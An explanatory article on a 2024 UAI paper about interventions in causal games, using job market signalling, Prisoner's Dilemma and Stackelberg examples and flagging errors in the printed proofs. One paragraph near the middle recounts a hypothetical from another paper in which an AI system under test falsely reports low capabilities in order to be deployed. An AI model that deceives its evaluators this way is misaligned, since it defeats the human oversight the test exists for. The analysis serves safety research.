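# "Characterising Interventions in Causal Games" and causal game theory for AI safety

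## What is a causal game, and why does it matter who knows of an intervention?

A causal game is a diagram of cause and effect in which some of the variables are the choices of self-interested agents. It is used to work out what happens when someone changes a situation from outside, such as a government introducing a tax or an engineer adding a rule to a piece of software. The effects are harder to work out for agents than for machines or weather, because agents react. A new road toll may lead drivers to take another route if they know about it, but otherwise it changes only what they pay.

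*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, by Manuj Mishra, James Fox and Michael Wooldridge, studies changes that some agents know about and others do not. It identifies four basic operations from which one can build any outside change to a causal game, and describes how to calculate the result when each agent responds only to the changes it knows about. The paper is theoretical, and its intended application is the design of safe AI systems. It was published at the 2024 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), in *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research*, volume 244, pages 2560 to 2572.

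*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) introduced causal games slightly before the UAI paper. Fox and Wooldridge co-wrote both papers, while Lewis Hammond and Tom Everitt co-wrote only the earlier one. Much of the UAI paper's theory also appears in section 6.4 of Fox's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Causality and Strategic Reasoning* (2024).

### The job market game

These works share a running example, which Fox adapts from the economist Michael Spence's model of job market signalling. A worker is either hard-working or lazy, with equal probability. The worker knows which, and decides whether to go to university. A firm then decides whether to offer the worker a job. The firm wants to hire hard workers, but its automated hiring system can detect only whether the worker has a degree.

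A job is worth 5 to the worker. Going to university lowers a hard worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2, since lazy workers suffer more from three years of study. The firm gains 3 from hiring a hard worker and loses 2 from hiring a lazy one. It loses 1 for the missed opportunity if it rejects a hard worker, and nothing if it rejects a lazy one. University teaches nothing of value in this game, so the firm's payoff depends only on the worker's temperament and the hiring decision, and a degree matters to the firm only for what it might reveal about that temperament.

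### From causal networks to games

Leave strategy aside for a moment and suppose that everyone acts from fixed habit. Temperament (T) influences education (E), and education influences the job offer (O), which gives the diagram T → E → O. Attach to each variable the probabilities of its values given the variables that point into it, and the probability of any complete course of events is a product:

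P(T, E, O) = P(T) × P(E | T) × P(O | E).

This is a Bayesian network. It is a *causal* Bayesian network if the arrows represent influence and not just correlation, so that changing a variable from outside can affect only variables downstream of it. The do-operator denotes such a change. To compute the effect of do(E = university), we delete the factor P(E | T), set E to "university", and leave the other factors unchanged. In the diagram, this removes the arrow from T to E.

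Observing a variable and intervening on it can then lead to different conclusions. Suppose half of hard-working people and no lazy people go to university. An employer who sees a degree can be certain that its holder is hard-working. But if a government sends everybody to university, a degree-holder is hard-working with probability 1/2, the same as in the whole population, because sending people to university does not change their temperament.

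The diagram also shows which variables can carry information about which others, through a test called d-separation. In a chain of arrows, or where two variables share a common cause, information passes along the path unless one knows the middle variable. Where two variables share a common effect, the path is blocked unless one knows the value of that effect or of something downstream of it. In the job market, for example, once one knows whether a worker has a degree, learning that the firm made an offer gives no further information about the worker's temperament, because the firm knew nothing else about the worker.

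*Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2003) turns a network into a game by letting some of the variables be choices. It uses three kinds of variable. Chance variables, such as temperament, have fixed probabilities. Decision variables, such as education and the job offer, each belong to an agent, who chooses their probabilities. Utility variables hold the agents' payoffs. An arrow into a decision means that the agent observes the variable at its tail, so there is no arrow from temperament to the job offer, because the firm cannot see who is lazy. The usual game tree represents the firm's one decision as four separate nodes and marks which of them the firm cannot tell apart.

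At each decision, an agent supplies a *decision rule*, which sets the probability of each action given what the agent observes. An agent's decision rules together form its *policy*. Once every agent has a policy, no probabilities are missing, and the diagram is an ordinary Bayesian network that we can use to calculate each agent's expected payoff.

Koller and Milch's multi-agent influence diagrams need not be causal, since an arrow between two chance variables may represent only correlation. Hammond and colleagues define a causal game as one of these diagrams that becomes a causal Bayesian network whatever policies the agents choose, so the do-operator makes sense in it.

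### Drawing the choice of policy

So far the diagram shows what agents do but not how they come to do it. The firm's hiring rule depends on what sort of people go to university, and the worker's plans depend on the hiring rule, but no arrow represents either dependence. These are often the dependencies that matter most for the effects of an intervention.

Hammond and colleagues therefore give every variable a new parent, called a *mechanism variable*. A decision's mechanism variable represents its decision rule. The mechanism variable of a chance or utility variable represents its probabilities or payoffs, which the framework assumes all agents know. The game's original variables are called *object-level* variables, and the enlarged diagram is called the *mechanised graph*. New arrows point to each decision rule from the mechanisms that matter to the agent choosing that rule.

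In the job market game, the firm's hiring rule and the worker's education rule have arrows to each other. The share of hard workers in the population has arrows to both rules. The firm needs to know the share to judge applicants. The arrow to the worker's rule is more surprising, since the worker already knows their own temperament, but it is there because of a technicality. If there were no lazy workers, any plan for what a lazy worker would do would count as optimal, so the set of optimal plans depends on the share. There is no arrow from the firm's payoffs to the worker's rule, because a worker who knows the hiring rule doesn't need to know the firm's reasons for it.

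One need not find these arrows by intuition. For agents who best-respond, Hammond and colleagues prove a test that uses only the diagram. Take the mechanised graph without any arrows between mechanisms. A mechanism matters to a decision rule if it is connected, in the sense of d-separation, to what the agent observes, or if it is connected to the agent's downstream payoffs once one knows the decision and the observations. (A decision that cannot affect its owner's payoff is exempt, since every rule for it is equally good.)

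The two arrows between the worker's rule and the firm's rule form a loop, which can have several solutions or none. What counts as a solution depends on how we assume agents choose. The framework expresses this assumption as a relation for each decision. For each setting of the mechanisms that matter to the decision, the relation lists the decision rules the agent might adopt. It may list several, because the agent can be indifferent between them. A *rational outcome* is a set of policies that satisfies all of these relations at once. The relations can describe agents who settle for "good enough" or act at random. If they describe best responses, the rational outcomes of the job market game are its Nash equilibria, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy.

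### The equilibria of the job market

Let x be the probability that an applicant is hard-working, given what the firm can see. On average, hiring yields 3x − 2(1 − x) = 5x − 2 and rejecting yields −x, so hiring is better when x is above 1/3, and the firm is indifferent when x is exactly 1/3. Half of all workers are hard-working, so a firm that learns nothing from education hires everyone.

Fox lists three families of equilibria. The last column of the table gives the worker's expected payoff, averaged over the two temperaments.

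| Equilibria | Who goes to university | Graduates get an offer | Non-graduates get an offer | Worker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-university | Nobody | With any probability from 0 to 1 | Always | 5 |
| Mixed | Half of the hard workers, no lazy ones | Always | With probability 4/5 | 4 |
| All-university | Everybody | Always | With any probability from 0 to 3/5 | 7/2 |

In the no-university equilibria, workers get the job without a degree, so studying would only lower their payoff. The firm never meets a graduate, so its rule for graduates can be anything without affecting its own payoff.

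In the mixed equilibrium, a hard worker gets 5 − 1 = 4 from going to university and 5 × 4/5 = 4 from not going, so is willing to do either. A lazy worker would get only 3 from going, so doesn't go. One third of non-graduates are then hard workers, which is exactly the firm's threshold, so the firm is willing to hire some and reject others.

In the all-university equilibria, every worker goes to university because the firm is less likely to hire non-graduates. A lazy worker gets 5 − 2 = 3 by going and would get 5 times the non-graduate hiring probability by not going, so that probability cannot exceed 3/5. The worker's expected payoff of 7/2 is the average of 4 for the hard-working type and 3 for the lazy type.

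The firm's expected payoff is 1/2 in all these equilibria, the same as if it ignored education and hired everyone, and all the studying in the mixed and all-university cases is wasted.

Because the game has several equilibria, Hammond and colleagues answer a question about it by giving a set of values, one for each rational outcome that fits the question. For example, we might ask for the expected payoff of a worker we *observe* to have gone to university. The observation rules out the no-university equilibria. In the mixed equilibrium, such a worker is certainly hard-working and gets 4, while in the all-university equilibria the expected payoff is 7/2. The answer is therefore the set containing 4 and 7/2.

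### Sending everyone to university

Now suppose that a government sends every worker to university, whatever the worker's temperament. What is the worker's expected payoff?

If the firm does not know of the intervention, it keeps its earlier hiring rule. The average cost of university is 3/2, so if the firm hires graduates with probability q, the worker's expected payoff is 5q − 3/2. In the mixed and all-university equilibria, q is 1 and the payoff is 7/2. In the no-university equilibria, q can be anything from 0 to 1 because there are no graduates to hire, but after the intervention it applies to every worker. If q is 0, the worker pays for university, never gets a job, and has an expected payoff of −3/2. The expected payoff can therefore be any value from −3/2 to 7/2, though Hammond and colleagues and Fox both give only the two end points. A rule of rejecting all graduates is not absurd,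 because a firm that has never seen one might suppose that only an odd, and probably lazy, applicant would have a degree.

If the firm does know of the intervention, it recalculates its hiring rule. All applicants now have degrees and half are hard-working, above the threshold of 1/3, so the firm hires them all. The worker's payoff is 5 − 3/2 = 7/2, whichever equilibrium came before. The firm also gains from knowing. It earns 1/2, whereas a firm that did not know and rejected every graduate would earn −1/2.

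Hammond and colleagues call an intervention *pre-policy* if the agents learn of it before choosing their policies, and *post-policy* if they have already chosen. To calculate a pre-policy effect, one changes the game and then solves it; for a post-policy effect, one solves the original game and then changes it. In the mechanised graph, the same do-operator can represent both. Sending everyone to university without the firm's knowledge intervenes on the object-level variable, education, and has no effect on how anyone chose their decision rules. Doing it openly intervenes on the worker's decision *rule*, which has an arrow to the firm's rule, so it affects the firm's rule too. Hammond and colleagues stress that the distinction depends on the information agents have when they choose their policies, not on the order of play.

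Fox's other example is a lottery, known to the firm, that sends each worker to university with probability 1/2. A degree now reveals nothing about temperament, so the firm hires graduates and non-graduates alike. The worker always gets the job and pays for university half the time, for an expected payoff of 5 − 3/4 = 17/4. This is worse than the no-university equilibria but better than the other two, since the lottery removes the signal that had made people study. If the firm did not know of the lottery, the worker's expected payoff could be anywhere from 7/4 to 17/4. The lottery also shows why intervening on a decision rule differs from observing one. Workers do not behave this way in any equilibrium of the original game, so nobody could observe this behaviour there, and only an intervention can bring it about.

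In both examples, only the firm's knowledge matters, because the worker has no decision left to make. But many interventions leave several agents with choices, and only some of those agents may know of the intervention. Suppose the government introduces a bursary that covers the whole cost of university, and tells workers but not firms. Treating the bursary as pre-policy would wrongly let the firm revise its hiring rule, and treating it as post-policy would wrongly stop workers from responding to the money. The 2023 definitions offer only these two treatments, so either all agents can adapt to a given intervention or none can. Hammond and colleagues remarked that it would be simple to combine pre-policy and post-policy questions, but did not develop the idea. Mishra and colleagues remove the all-or-none restriction. They call an intervention *visible* to an agent if that agent can adapt its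 policy to it, and each agent may have its own set of visible interventions.

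## What are the four basic interventions, and how can agents know of different ones?

Mishra and colleagues build every intervention from four *primitive interventions*: fixing an object-level variable, fixing a mechanism variable, adding a variable, and removing one. The job market can illustrate all four. Without the payoffs, its joint distribution is P(T) × P(E | T) × P(O | E), where T is temperament, E is education and O is the job offer.

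### The four operations

*Fixing an object-level variable* replaces its factor in the product. The new factor may depend on different variables from the old one, in which case the arrows into the variable change to match. If a government sends workers to university by lottery, education no longer depends on temperament. The arrow from T to E disappears, and the product becomes

P(T) × P*(E) × P(O | E),

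where P* marks the new factor. An intervention is *hard* if it gives the variable one value for certain, as when everybody goes to university, and *soft* otherwise. The lottery is soft. So is a scheme that sends all the hard workers and a third of the lazy ones, which keeps the arrow from temperament and changes only the probabilities.

*Fixing a mechanism variable* gives a chance or utility variable new probabilities or payoffs. For example, it could increase the share of hard workers in the population. For a decision, it replaces the relation that lists the decision rules the agent might adopt. A hard intervention leaves only one rule, as when a law obliges the firm to hire every applicant. A soft intervention changes how the agent chooses a rule. The firm's owners might replace a manager who maximises profit with one who accepts any hiring rule that avoids a loss. The arrows into the mechanism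 variable may change, but those between object-level variables do not. The product also keeps its form, though the numbers in it may change.

*Adding a variable* multiplies the product by a new factor and gives each of the new variable's children an extra parent. Suppose every applicant must now send the firm a school report (S), which depends on temperament. New arrows run from T to S and from S to O, and the product becomes

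P(T) × P(E | T) × P*(S | T) × P(O | E, S).

*Removing a variable* deletes its factor and all its arrows. If the universities closed, the product would shrink to P(T) × P(O), and the firm would have to decide without any information about applicants.

Adding or removing a variable also changes what its children depend on. The original game has no probabilities for an offer given a school report, but the offer is a decision, so the firm can choose a new rule for it. If the child is a chance variable, whoever makes the change must also supply its new probabilities, which amounts to fixing that variable too. After any change to the object-level variables, we must also redraw the arrows between mechanisms, since different mechanisms may now matter to the agents.

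Adding or deleting a single arrow needs no further primitive. We add an arrow from X to Y by fixing Y with a factor that has X as an extra parent, and delete it by fixing Y with a factor that omits X. Fox takes these factors from the existing joint distribution. A new arrow therefore has no effect at first, because X gives no further information about Y once we know Y's existing parents. If Y is a decision, the agent can now also observe X, but its behaviour changes only when it chooses a rule that uses X. Deleting an arrow averages over the values of X, so the new factor can depend on the policies that agents were following. For example, if the firm could no longer observe education, it would keep making offers at its old overall rate until it chose a new hiring rule.

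Any of the four interventions can be visible to some agents and not to others. An agent adapts to the changes that have been made by the point in the calculation where it chooses. In the 2023 account, by contrast, which agents can adapt depends on the kind of variable that changes.

### Can the four operations produce every intervention?

The primitive interventions are *sound*, meaning that each one is a causal intervention, and *complete*, meaning that every causal intervention is equivalent to some series of them (Theorem 1). An intervention is defined very broadly here, as any function that takes the joint distributions of a game's rational outcomes, along with the rationality relations, and returns new distributions and relations.

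Soundness follows almost directly from the definitions. The proof, which Fox also gives, assumes that three of the operations change only the distribution and that fixing a mechanism variable changes only the relations. This is correct for decision rules, but fixing the mechanism of a chance or utility variable changes a factor of the distribution. The error is easy to correct because replacing a factor is also a valid intervention.

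To prove completeness, one builds the new game from nothing:

1. Add every variable of the new game, with its factor.
2. Remove every variable of the old game.
3. Attach to each decision in the new game the relation by which its owner chooses.

The old and new variables can coexist with no arrows between them, so removing the old ones doesn't affect the new ones. This method is very roundabout for small changes. The job market has five object-level variables (temperament, two decisions and two payoffs), so raising the cost of university would take five additions, five removals and two new relations, even though fixing one variable would be enough. Fox notes that there are shorter routes when the two games overlap.

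Theorem 1 therefore guarantees that we can use the four operations to describe any change from one causal game to another, so a method that handles all four can handle every intervention. However, one operation is redundant, because fixing an object-level variable is the same as removing it and adding a replacement. Mishra and colleagues keep fixing as a separate operation for convenience. The proof also doesn't separate changes that people could make in practice from those they couldn't. Under the theorem, demolishing a labour market and building another with more expensive universities is equivalent to raising the fees.

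### Putting different views in order

Fox gives an example in which each agent knows something that the other doesn't. The worker has an alternative job offer, unknown to the firm, and the firm has new hiring quotas, unknown to the worker. The game they play has both, but the worker chooses a policy for a game with only the offer, and the firm chooses one for a game with only the quotas.

Theorem 2 shows how to fit such differing views into one calculation. For any set of interventions, and whichever part of it each agent sees, there is an ordered series of primitive interventions that includes, for each agent, a point at which the game is exactly the one that agent sees.

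The proof shows how to write the series. The series starts with the changes that everyone sees. It then takes the agents one at a time, each time undoing the previous view and applying the changes that the next agent sees. Undoing a view is possible because every primitive has an inverse. We can give a fixed variable its old factor or relation back, remove an added variable, and restore a removed one.

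We have to undo the changes from latest to earliest, because their order matters. If we fix education at "university" and then at "no university", nobody goes to university, but if we reverse the order, everybody does. For the same reason, each agent's set of visible interventions needs its own order, which the theorem's statement leaves out.

For the worker and the firm, the series is:

1. Add the alternative job offer. The worker chooses.
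2. Remove the alternative offer and impose the quotas. The firm chooses.

The construction stops there, at the game as the firm sees it. But the worker actually has another offer, so the payoffs would be wrong. We need one more step to restore that offer after both agents have chosen. Theorem 2 is still correct, since it requires only that the series pass through each agent's view. We need the extra step whenever the last agent's view differs from the game actually played.

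### Calculating the answer

Algorithm 1 uses the series to answer questions about the game. It begins by splitting the interventions into groups P₀, P₁, …, Pₘ and the agents into matching groups A₀, A₁, …, Aₘ. The agents in Aⱼ see the game as it stands after all the interventions up to and including Pⱼ. Some groups may be empty. The algorithm should then go through the groups in order, doing the following for each:

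1. Apply the interventions in Pⱼ. If one of them takes over an agent's decision or decision rule, that agent no longer has a choice to make.
2. Find the rational outcomes of the resulting game, letting everyone who has yet to choose do so freely and holding the earlier choices fixed. If there are several outcomes, pick one at random, with equal probability.
3. Fix the policies of the agents in Aⱼ as they are in that outcome. Discard the policies of agents in later groups, who will choose when their turn comes.

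Once every agent has a policy, we take any extra step needed to reach the actual game, multiply the factors to get the joint distribution, and read the answer from it. Pre-policy interventions are the special case in which all the agents choose their policies after the change, and post-policy interventions are the special case in which they all choose before it.

In the June 2024 preprint by Mishra and colleagues, and in Fox's thesis, the steps are in a different order, and each round solves the game and fixes the policies of Aⱼ before applying Pⱼ. Each group therefore chooses in the game that the previous group was meant to see. In the example above, the worker would choose before the alternative offer appeared. The firm would choose with that offer in place and without its own quotas, although it knows about the quotas and not the offer. Applying Pⱼ at the start of the round, as in the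 steps above, makes the algorithm agree with Theorem 2.

The printed loop also has a smaller fault, which is that it keeps a list of agents whose choices an intervention has taken over but never removes anyone from it. Suppose only the firm hears, falsely, that the government will send everyone to university. In the firm's view the worker has no choice, so the algorithm adds the worker to the list. When we undo the change to reach the worker's view, the worker should be free to choose again, but the algorithm still leaves the worker out.

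Picking an outcome at random also means that a single run of Algorithm 1 gives only one of the answers that the 2023 approach would give. Averaging over many runs gives every equilibrium the same weight, but the theory does not imply that agents are equally likely to settle on each. The job market has infinitely many equilibria, so "equal probability" is not well defined there until one chooses how to distribute probability over them. Following every rational outcome through the loop and collecting the results avoids both problems.

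Fox states that the algorithm always finishes if agents best-respond, because a Nash equilibrium always exists. This requires agents to remember what they previously knew and did. Otherwise, as he discusses elsewhere in the thesis, there may be no equilibrium in the kind of policies used here.

### A reward that only Alice knows about

Mishra and colleagues illustrate partial visibility with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Alice and Bob each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table gives Alice's payoff first.

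| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | −1, −1 | −5, 0 |
| Alice defects | 0, −5 | −2, −2 |

Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect, with a total payoff of −4. If an intervention raises each player's payoff for mutual cooperation to 0, mutual defection is still an equilibrium, but mutual cooperation becomes one too. When Bob cooperates, Alice now gets 0 whether she cooperates or defects, so she gains nothing by defecting, and the same is true of Bob when Alice cooperates.

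Only Alice believes there is a reward. This could be because someone deceived her about a reward that doesn't exist, or hid a real reward from Bob.

To deceive Alice, we apply the reward, let her choose, and withdraw it before Bob chooses. With the reward in place there are two equilibria, so Alice cooperates with probability 1/2. After the withdrawal, Bob is playing the original game and defects. If Alice cooperated, the payoffs are −5 and 0, for a total of −5. If she defected, they are −2 each, for a total of −4. The expected total is −4.5, the figure Mishra and colleagues give. Promising Alice a false reward makes the players worse off on average than leaving the game alone.

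We can hide a real reward from Bob by letting him choose his policy in the original game, where he defects, and fixing that policy. Then we apply the reward and let Alice choose. Because Bob is certain to defect, she gets −5 by cooperating and −2 by defecting, so she defects and the total is −4.

The total can be −4.5 in this version too, but only if Alice assumes Bob can still respond to the reward. To model this, we put Alice first. We apply the reward, fix her policy, withdraw the reward, let Bob choose, and then restore the reward, because it is real. Theorem 2 allows either order of agents, but the order changes the result.

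The difference arises because agents who choose early in the loop assume that everyone still to choose sees the same game as they do, while agents who choose late respond to policies already fixed, even when those policies rest on facts the late choosers don't know. One way to make the order irrelevant is to solve each agent's view separately, without fixing any policies from other views, and keep only that agent's own policy. Each agent then assumes that all the others see the same game as it does, and both versions of the example give −4.5.

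Even with this assumption, Alice will cooperate only if she is certain that Bob will too. Defecting *weakly dominates* cooperating, meaning that it is never worse and is sometimes better. If Alice thinks that Bob will defect with probability ε, she expects −5ε from cooperating and −2ε from defecting, so she will defect if ε is above zero. Her certainty makes sense only if she thinks Bob knows of the reward. If she knew that he didn't, she would expect him to defect and would do the same.

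*Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) illustrates how such misplaced certainty can matter in tests of AI systems, using an example in which a human tests whether a system reports its capabilities honestly. The human can see the capabilities directly and will deploy the system only if the report is true. The system wants to be deployed, but it wrongly believes that the human can see only the report and that the human wants to avoid deploying a highly capable system. It also believes that the human shares this view of the test. A highly capable system therefore reports low capabilities, and the human, who can see that the report is false, doesn't deploy it. Foxabbott and colleagues point out that this behaviour is not an equilibrium of either the real game or the game the system believes it is playing. Similarly, Alice cooperating while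 Bob defects is not an equilibrium with or without the reward.

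## How can a designer use interventions to change what agents do?

Mechanism design is the branch of game theory that starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules (the "mechanism") under which self-interested agents will bring it about. For example, an auctioneer who wants people to bid what an item is worth to them can sell it to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid.

Mishra and colleagues treat the designer's rules as interventions on a causal game and consider two kinds of goal. A *qualitative specification* lists which mechanisms an agent's policy may depend on and which it may not. A *quantitative specification* sets bounds on outcomes, such as the chance that a worker finds a job.

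### Making the firm ignore the worker's policy

Suppose a designer wants to stop the firm's hiring rule in the job market game from depending on the worker's education rule.

The direct way is to dictate the hiring rule, for instance with a law that requires the firm to hire every applicant. This fixes the firm's mechanism variable and removes every arrow into it, so the firm's hiring rule no longer responds to anything else. If the share of hard workers fell to one in ten, the firm would still have to hire everyone, at an average loss of 1.5 per applicant, compared with 0.1 if it rejected everyone.

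Alternatively, the designer can leave the firm alone and set the worker's education, say by lottery. The firm can still respond to the share of hard workers and to its own payoffs. Setting education intervenes on an object-level variable, but it also removes an arrow between two mechanism variables, which Mishra and colleagues call a *side effect*.

We can trace the side effect with the graphical test for which mechanisms matter to a decision rule. Two paths connect the worker's rule to the firm's:

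- worker's rule → education
- worker's rule → education ← temperament → firm's payoff

The short path ends at something the firm observes, and it matters only for a technical reason. The worker's rule determines whether the firm ever meets a graduate, and if the firm never meets one, any rule for graduates is optimal. The long path is the strategically important one. It is open because education is a common effect of the worker's rule and temperament, and the firm knows the worker's education. A firm that sees a degree therefore needs to know the worker's rule to infer the worker's temperament.

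Once a lottery decides education, the worker's rule no longer affects it, so both paths are cut at their first arrow. The lottery also cuts the arrow from temperament to education, which the designer didn't need to do. A scheme that favoured hard workers would keep that arrow and still stop the worker's rule from affecting education.

A third option is to hide education from the firm by deleting the arrow from education to the job offer. Because half of workers are hard-working, the firm then hires everyone. Nobody has a reason to study, so the worker gets a payoff of 5, compared with 17/4 under an open lottery that sends half of workers to university. The firm gets 1/2, the same as in every equilibrium of the original game.

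Hiding information can also do harm. If only a quarter of workers were hard-working, a firm that couldn't see degrees would reject everyone, and workers would get 0. When the firm can see degrees, there is an equilibrium in which all the hard workers and two thirds of the lazy ones go to university, and the firm hires two fifths of graduates and no one else. Hard workers then get 1 on average and lazy ones get 0, so the average across all workers is 1/4. The firm is no worse off than if it rejected everyone.

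### When does an intervention have a side effect?

Proposition 1 of the paper, which Fox also gives, states that an intervention on a variable X stops a decision rule from depending on a mechanism if every path connecting the mechanism to the decision rule contains an arrow into X that the intervention deletes. An intervention that adds arrows can create a dependence by opening a new path.

The idea is sound, but the printed condition covers only arrows between object-level variables, so it misses both of the side effects above. When we fix education, the short path contains no such arrow, because it runs straight from the worker's rule to the worker's decision. When we hide education from the firm, the arrow we delete isn't on either path. Hiding education changes what the firm observes, so the short path no longer ends at an observation, and the long path is blocked because the firm no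 longer knows the value of the common effect.

Proposition 1 remains true for interventions that only delete arrows, but it doesn't detect all their side effects. For interventions that also add arrows, it also requires that no new path opens. A simpler method that handles all these cases is to redraw the graph after the intervention, including the arrows from mechanisms to their own variables, and run the original test again.

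If no path remains, the firm has no incentive to adapt to the worker's policy, whatever the game's probabilities and payoffs. This property is called *incentive invariance*. The test is useful because a designer can establish this property from the diagram, even if they can't measure how much lazy workers dislike studying.

### How many interventions are needed?

The *minimum intervention set* is meant to be the smallest set of object-level variables that a designer must intervene on to break a dependence between mechanisms. Its size would then measure how robust the dependence is to outside interference.

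Fox's thesis and the UAI paper define the set differently. Both first list, for each path, the variables that have an incoming arrow on it. The thesis then takes the variables that appear in every list, while the UAI paper takes a smallest *hitting set*, which contains at least one variable from each list.

The job market shows why the change matters. The firm's hiring rule depends on the share of hard workers through two paths:

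- share → temperament → education
- share → temperament → firm's payoff

If we count arrows between object-level variables, the list for one path contains only education, and the list for the other contains only the firm's payoff. The smallest hitting set therefore contains both variables. The designer must stop education from depending on temperament, perhaps with a lottery, and do the same for the firm's payoff, perhaps with a subsidy that makes lazy workers as profitable as hard-working ones. The intersection of the two lists is empty, so using it instead would wrongly imply that the designer need not do anything.

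The intersection can also be larger than necessary. If the only path runs from a mechanism to A, then to B and then to C, the intersection contains both B and C, even though breaking the path at either one would be enough.

The hitting set is therefore the better definition, but it has the same problem with arrows as Proposition 1. For the dependence of the firm's rule on the worker's rule, the short path has no arrow between object-level variables, so its list is empty and no set can hit it. We could also count the arrow from each mechanism to its own variable, but every path begins with such an arrow, so the minimum would always be one and would not measure robustness. Fixing education alone would cut the worker's rule off from the firm's, and fixing temperament alone would do the same for the share of hard workers.

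A more informative measure could forbid intervening on the variable whose mechanism is in question, and count hiding information as a way to break a path. Breaking the firm's dependence on the worker's rule would then take one intervention, and breaking its dependence on the share of hard workers would take two.

### Setting bounds on outcomes

Making a policy independent of something doesn't ensure a good result, as the case of hidden degrees showed. A designer may care more about the result itself and want to put a bound on it. Since a game can have several equilibria, a cautious designer will want the bound to hold in all of them.

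In the original job market, the worker is certain of a job in every equilibrium except the mixed one. There, a lazy worker's chance is 4/5 and a hard worker's is 9/10, since half of the hard workers have degrees, so the overall chance is 17/20. (The June 2024 preprint by Mishra and colleagues gives 9/10 as the overall figure.)

Their example of a quantitative goal is "EffortVille", where all workers are hard-working. The designer reaches it by fixing the mechanism variable for temperament. The firm gains 3 from each hire and loses 1 from each rejection, so it hires any kind of applicant that it actually meets. Two families of equilibria remain:

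| Who goes to university | Graduates get an offer | Non-graduates get an offer | Worker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | With any probability from 0 to 1 | Always | 5 |
| Everybody | Always | With any probability from 0 to 4/5 | 4 |

The preprint's list of these equilibria switches the labels for going and not going to university. There is no equilibrium in which some workers go and others don't, because the firm would then hire both groups and studying would gain workers nothing. The worker gets a job in every equilibrium, so EffortVille meets the goal.

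How hard-working must the population be? Let p be the share of hard workers, and suppose it is above 1/3. The mixed equilibrium exists for every such p below 1, because the firm is willing to reject some non-graduates as long as exactly one third of them are hard-working. For each lazy worker without a degree there is then half a hard worker without one, so non-graduates make up 3(1 − p)/2 of the population. One in five of them is rejected, and the chance of a job is

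1 − 3(1 − p)/10.

This gives 17/20 when p is 1/2, as before. If the designer wants the chance of a job in every equilibrium to be at least 95%, p must be at least 5/6, and if the designer wants it to be 100%, p must be 1.

The guarantee also depends on who knows about the change. If every worker became hard-working but nobody's policy adapted, every worker in the mixed equilibrium would have the hard worker's old chance of 9/10. A secret change therefore raises the worst case from 17/20 to only 9/10, while an open one raises it to 1.

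The everybody-goes equilibria in EffortVille are also rather fragile. Workers study because the firm would reject too many applicants without degrees, but the firm knows that those applicants would be hard-working, so rejecting them would hurt it. A Nash equilibrium allows this empty threat because no such applicant ever appears. Trembling-hand perfection, a stricter solution concept that Fox also extends to these games, requires a policy to remain sensible if other agents occasionally make mistakes. If workers sometimes forgot to enrol, the firm would want to hire them, and the reason for studying would disappear. The outcomes a designer has to guard against therefore depend on how one assumes the agents choose.

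### Committing to a policy

An agent can also act as the designer by fixing its own policy before others choose theirs. Mishra and colleagues represent this *commitment* as an intervention on the agent's decision rule. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, where the leader is the agent who commits and the follower is the other agent. Letchford (2013), in *Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games*, requires the commitment to be credible and the leader to communicate it before the follower decides.

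In the paper's example, the leader chooses Top or Bottom and the follower chooses Left or Right. The table gives the leader's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Top is better for the leader whatever the follower does. Without commitment, the follower therefore expects Top and chooses Left, and the leader gets 2. The leader would prefer the follower to choose Right, but the follower does so only if Bottom is likely enough. If the leader commits to Bottom, the follower chooses Right and the leader gets 3.

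The leader can do better still by committing to play Top with some probability t. The follower expects t from Left and 2(1 − t) from Right, so Right is at least as good when t is no more than 2/3. As long as the follower chooses Right, the leader expects 4t + 3(1 − t) = 3 + t. An even mix therefore gives the leader 3.5, and playing Top two thirds of the time gives 11/3. At exactly 2/3 the follower is indifferent, and by the usual convention it breaks the tie in the leader's favour. Without that convention, the leader can get as close to 11/3 as it likes by playing Top slightly less often.

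We can check that no other commitment is better by using the standard method Letchford describes, which finds the leader's best policy for each action the follower might take and compares the results. Left is a best response only if t is at least 2/3, and the leader then gets 1 + t, which is at most 2. So 11/3 is the best available. We don't need to consider followers who randomise, because a follower who knows the leader's policy faces a decision problem with no strategic element.

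The follower must know how likely the leader is to play each action, but must not see which one the leader plays. If the leader tossed a coin to choose between Top and Bottom and announced the result, the follower would play Left against Top and Right against Bottom, and the leader would average 2.5 instead of the 3.5 it gets when the result stays hidden. This is one reason to intervene on the decision rule rather than the decision.

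The leader's commitment can help or hurt the follower. If the leader commits to Bottom, the follower's payoff rises from 1 to 2. But the commitment that is best for the leader gives the follower only 2/3, less than the 1 it gets without commitment.

### Being seen to commit

If the leader commits to Bottom in secret, the follower still expects Top and chooses Left, so the leader gets 1. The paper prints 2 for this case, but that is what the leader gets by playing Top. The correction makes the example stronger, because it shows that a secret commitment is worse for the leader than none. Committing to Bottom helps the leader only through the follower's response, which raises the leader's payoff from 1 to 3 when the follower sees the commitment.

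The same is true of the best mix. If the leader plays Top two thirds of the time and the follower doesn't know, the leader gets 5/3, again less than 2. The risk is smaller in some applications, such as the security games Letchford discusses. In these games, a defender commits to a random pattern of patrols and an attacker chooses a target after watching them. Los Angeles International Airport began using software based on this approach in 2007 to schedule vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols. Under a natural restriction, the defender's best commitment is also a Nash equilibrium strategy, so it remains a sensible choice even if the attacker's surveillance fails.

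A follower may also see the leader's commitment imperfectly, which is a case between public and secret commitment. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in the observation eliminates the leader's advantage. Suppose in our example that the follower sees the leader's action but mistakes it for the other one 1% of the time. If neither player randomises, the follower knows in equilibrium what the leader will do, and so treats any surprising observation as a mistake. Since the follower then ignores what it sees, the leader does better with Top, and the outcome is again Top and Left.

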